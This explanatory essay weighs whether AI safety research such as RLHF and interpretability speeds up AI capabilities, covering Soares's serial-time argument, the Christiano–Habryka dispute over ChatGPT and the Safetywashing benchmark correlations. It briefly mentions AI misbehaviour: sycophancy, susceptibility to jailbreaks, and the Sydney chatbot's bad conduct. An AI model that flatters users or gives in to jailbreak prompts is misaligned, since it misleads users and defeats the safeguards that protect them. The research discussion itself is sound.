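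Asking what would happen if everyone did the same is most useful when people get private rewards for causing a shared harm. A researcher who wants a publication or a job offer as well as safer AI could talk themselves into a project whose public harm exceeds its public benefit, and the result would be bad if a whole field did that. Researchers can avoid this by ignoring the private rewards when they weigh a project's harms and benefits. They don't have to avoid every project with a side effect.

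### Whether alignment needs time more than people

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, objects to weighing units of safety progress against units of capabilities progress. He thinks the most important alignment work is serial: each step can begin only after the one before it is finished, so extra people cannot make up for lost years.

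His toy example supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 years of the parallel work.

Soares places observations of current models' behavior near the parallel end, because many people can make them at once. He places new theories of minds and optimization closer to the serial end, comparing them to general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of concentrated thought. He also suspects that a field sometimes needs a new generation to escape the misleading ideas of the last one.

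Christiano's complaint that Soares presented no real evidence or argument is a little harsh, since the historical comparisons are an argument. But Soares did not measure how serial alignment research is or show that capabilities research is less so. Capabilities research has serial steps too. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, and that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work and learn from each other's results. Trammell proposes giving the same research problem to increasingly large groups of AI agents and measuring how much faster they progress. Researchers could run such a test on alignment problems, which would provide some of the evidence Christiano found missing.

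AI could also shorten the serial part of alignment research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as people. At that speed, 25 years of thought would take ten months. But developers would have to trust those systems to do that research, and capabilities research would speed up too.

Even if Soares is right about serial time, the sharp cutoff in his example depends on knowing when AGI will arrive. Suppose instead that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in a 20-year period that includes the 25-year mark. Losing two years then raises the chance of running out of time by 10 percentage points. Losing 88 hours raises it by 1 in 2,000, and losing five minutes by about 1 in 2 million. A year of safety research offsets a risk that small if it helps with the serial work at all. If it doesn't help, as Soares suspects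 of a lot of current research, it can't offset even a tiny loss. His argument is therefore mainly a reason for junior researchers to choose different safety projects, such as theoretical ones.

In 2023 Soares called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked people who do it directly and for its own sake to stop. He exempted those who regretfully advance capabilities as a side effect of alignment research, although he would sometimes weigh the costs and benefits differently than they do. One reader objected that the request left nobody to persuade, because anyone who saw it would claim the exemption. Another replied that many people see advancing capabilities as a benefit rather than a cost, and that any of them could come across the request. A third thought the objection was good but still expected the request to have some effect.

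In the same discussion, a job seeker who was struggling to find a safety position asked whether it was acceptable to build websites or infrastructure for an AI company instead. One commenter recommended making products with existing models, and advised against even supporting work at a company advancing the frontier. Christiano's comparison of harm and benefit doesn't settle this case, because the job's only safety benefit would be the chance that the experience leads to safety work later.

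## Did RLHF and other safety work speed up AI?

RLHF is the hardest case for Shah's view. Researchers developed it partly because they worried about misaligned AI, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which brought a lot of money and attention to the field.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues looked for a way to train AI on goals that people can recognize but can't easily express as a formula. They hoped this would reduce the danger of AI systems pursuing objectives that differ from ours. They showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give every clip a score, r, that predicted these choices:

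P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The prediction is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A scores two points higher. Reinforcement learning then strengthened whatever behavior earned high scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Language models took longer. Christiano tried a prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI finished its first language project in 2019, and other colleagues later adapted the method for the company's products. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the result, InstructGPT, which OpenAI's alignment team made from GPT-3 in three steps:

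1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

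This does not mean that the small model was more capable. GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. More than half of the prompts asked for writing or brainstorming, where a model can please people without solving a hard problem. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a contrasting result on a task where models had to use feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, while the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time. The largest InstructGPT succeeded 35.6% of the time, so RLHF did not help on this task.

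InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading, common sense and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the last stage of training. RLHF seems mainly to have made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use.

Anthropic's scores for its Claude Sonnet models suggest that training after pretraining can add a lot to a model's abilities. But those scores don't measure the effect of RLHF, because much of today's reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions, such as working code, instead of answers that people like. Shah told 80,000 Hours that pretraining is still by far the most powerful way to put abilities into a model. He cited a paper in which Neel Nanda and others found that a substantial part of reasoning training teaches a model when to use steps it already learned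 in pretraining. That fits with Anthropic's scores, since a model that uses its skills at the right time will do better on tests.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that ChatGPT would have arrived far later without InstructGPT. ChatGPT then pushed Google to compete harder and drew many billions of dollars into AGI projects. Christiano, who worked on InstructGPT and so has a stake in the answer, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). His main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

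Christiano's easiest claim to test is that imitation learning, the first of InstructGPT's three steps, works nearly as well as RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model that had learned only by imitation, and raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. RLHF was a clear improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how many customers OpenAI would have lost without it.

Christiano relied on a comparison of two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and thought the difference was real but modest. The older model was trained to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, while the newer one was trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. But OpenAI may also have trained them on different data. And because both models learned from human ratings, comparing them can't show what ChatGPT would have been like without such ratings.

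Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was a better test. He relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly in early 2023 that he called it "economically unviable". One commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly. Another commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent terrible ones, which would matter greatly to a company protecting its reputation.

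It is harder to check whether others would soon have used RLHF anyway. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and that the only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. He wanted examples of teams with no such connection.

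Christiano attributed most of the excitement to the free public release, which let anyone talk to a model when few people had noticed how good models had become. He expected them to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before, but it was kept for research and attracted almost no attention. So RLHF was not enough to cause the excitement, though a free chatbot without RLHF might not have caused it either. Christiano thought critics should object to a company's decision to generate hype, not to the safety research that made the product better.

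He also thought safety-minded people had sped up AI much more by helping to train GPT-3, which was a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities. Habryka partly agreed. He guessed the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than their tone suggests. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable at first, but accepted it after Habryka explained that he put total investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the increase was only 2–5%. Christiano guessed that the release brought AGI closer by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly into AGI and might set off a race. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. If its share was exactly half,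 their estimates imply that RLHF brought AGI closer by between half a week and eight weeks, or less if somebody else would soon have developed RLHF anyway.

In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no benefit either. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that one has to compare the sizes of the harm and the benefit. He thought RLHF let researchers study problems that appear only after the simple ones are solved. It was also a first step toward methods such as debate, in which AI systems criticize each other's answers to help a human judge.

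But Christiano admitted that he had misjudged the timing. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models of about 7 billion parameters, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. He considered this the most convincing argument that the work had achieved little.

### When safety makes a product better

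RLHF mattered commercially because a model is easier to sell if it does what customers want. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Shah described the same pressure at DeepMind. He said that alignment work, or more broadly making sure a model does good things and not bad ones, had become "sort of the bottleneck" to releasing useful products. DeepMind already had the capabilities for many products, but it wasn't clear that it could control them well enough.

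Christiano thought this was true of much safety research. Unreliable models are hard to use in a business, and a search company can't easily release one that confidently makes things up. Hendrycks accepted that safety helps sales, but thought the effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also warned that people who worry about every indirect effect would have to stop discussing the dangers of AI, because that also attracts investment.

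Shah's example of MONA shows how hard it can be to tell whether a safety method will help or hurt performance. Under MONA, an overseer judges each step and will sometimes reject a brilliant one. If people had scored the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, it could not have learned good moves that looked bad to them. Shah still guessed that MONA would improve today's models, but it would need much more human input, so a company might not find it worthwhile.

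Some advocates of a pause object to safety work at AI companies for a different reason. Remmelt Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours in 2023 that its job board sent talented, idealistic people to OpenAI and Anthropic. Ellen argued that these companies use alignment work to look responsible, resist stricter laws and recruit more idealists. The board also listed jobs in IT support and product development. 80,000 Hours removed one engineering job that had come to look more focused on capabilities. But it replied that safety research at these companies was not harmful on balance, and that even some non-safety roles could be good career steps.

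Christiano's cost-benefit model leaves out the effects on reputation and recruitment that worry Ellen. Nobody in the exchange measured these effects. They could be large for a famous researcher who reassures the public by working at a company, but a new employee does much less for the company's image. Ellen's objection to product jobs is stronger, since people in those jobs advance the company's business on purpose.

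### Can researchers recognize a risky project?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, looks safer than RLHF because it doesn't usually involve training a better model. Hendrycks could not name a state-of-the-art model that interpretability research had made more accurate. Christiano thought the side effects on capabilities were often far from zero, especially if the research really explained what models do.

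Another commenter cited the 2022 paper that introduced H3, an alternative to the transformer, which is the standard design for language models. H3's designers used small test tasks to find out what transformers did better than rival designs, and they took one of these tasks from interpretability research on how transformers continue repeated patterns. They tested H3 only in models much smaller than the largest at the time, so the paper did not refute Hendrycks's claim. But it does show how understanding one design can help someone invent another.

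Hendrycks wanted safety researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities, and to check this by measurement. He agreed that the ratio of safety to capabilities is what matters in the end. But he thought researchers would misjudge that ratio, because they have strong incentives to make models better and are good at finding excuses, and that a strict rule would be harder to bend. For example, he suggested dividing truthfulness into accuracy, honesty, and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Working on accuracy advances capabilities, but working on the other two need not.

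Christiano preferred to weigh the safety gained against the time lost, and complained that people often use "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. He thought Hendrycks's rule would hold back safety research too much, because that research often makes progress by fixing problems that users already have.

InstructGPT shows why the rule is hard to check by measurement. Its scores on several standard tests went down, so a researcher who looked only at those would have concluded that RLHF was harmless. Hendrycks counts helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, so the improvement would have counted as a capabilities gain under his definition, but a researcher would have had to measure those abilities to see it.

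Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, with Hendrycks as a co-author, measured how closely safety tests follow general capabilities. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into one capabilities score using the weights that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models with higher capabilities scores also ranked higher on safety tests. In this selection of their results, a higher test score always means a safer model:

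| Test | What it rewards | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
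| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capabilities. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which tests these would be by argument alone. For example, two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy sound almost the same, but one had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy and the other 20.1%. They recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety test report its correlation with capabilities.

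But a high correlation shows only that more capable models tend to score better, not that work on a safety problem speeds up AI. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, without being larger. The correlation is more useful as a warning that better scores may be due to greater capability, in which case companies would probably have achieved them anyway. The study also left out interpretability, because that field had no well-established tests, so it can't settle the argument about H3.

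There is some evidence that people can recognize a risky project by asking what stops companies from selling AI. Habryka said he had argued for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. As he remembered it, Christiano had answered that if so, people working on capabilities would already be doing it. Habryka admitted that his memory might be wrong, and one successful prediction is weak evidence. But if he remembered correctly, Christiano's argument was a poor guide in this case, and researchers should be careful about using it to dismiss side effects.

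### What one large accident does to the average

If side effects are usually tiny but occasionally huge, most researchers will see nothing wrong with their own work even when the average harm is high. Suppose safety researchers had done 2,000 person-years of work by the time of ChatGPT, and RLHF was their only large accident. If it sped up AI by half a week to eight weeks, the average speedup was 2.5 to 40 minutes per person-year. Christiano's figures gave about five minutes. With his other assumptions unchanged, 40 minutes would raise the harm from 10% of the benefit to about 77%. A group of 100 researchers would still have about a 60% chance of going ten years without such an accident.

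The researchers most likely to speed up AI are not typical. Christiano very roughly guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Three days over four years is about 200 times the average researcher's effect. He thought he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most in that period, but not among the top ten. He had helped invent RLHF, he worked at a leading company, and whole teams spent years making the method usable in products.

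A junior researcher rarely has that kind of help. Companies are also slow to adopt outside work. Shah said that Google DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time. Even a good dataset may be unusable because it makes the model worse at something unrelated.

The chance is not zero, however, because a junior researcher can make a dataset, and datasets are among the easiest contributions for a company to adopt. A dataset that improves models on many tasks and solves a problem AI companies' customers complain about could spread quickly. Before publishing such a dataset, a junior researcher has good reason to ask a more experienced colleague about its side effects.
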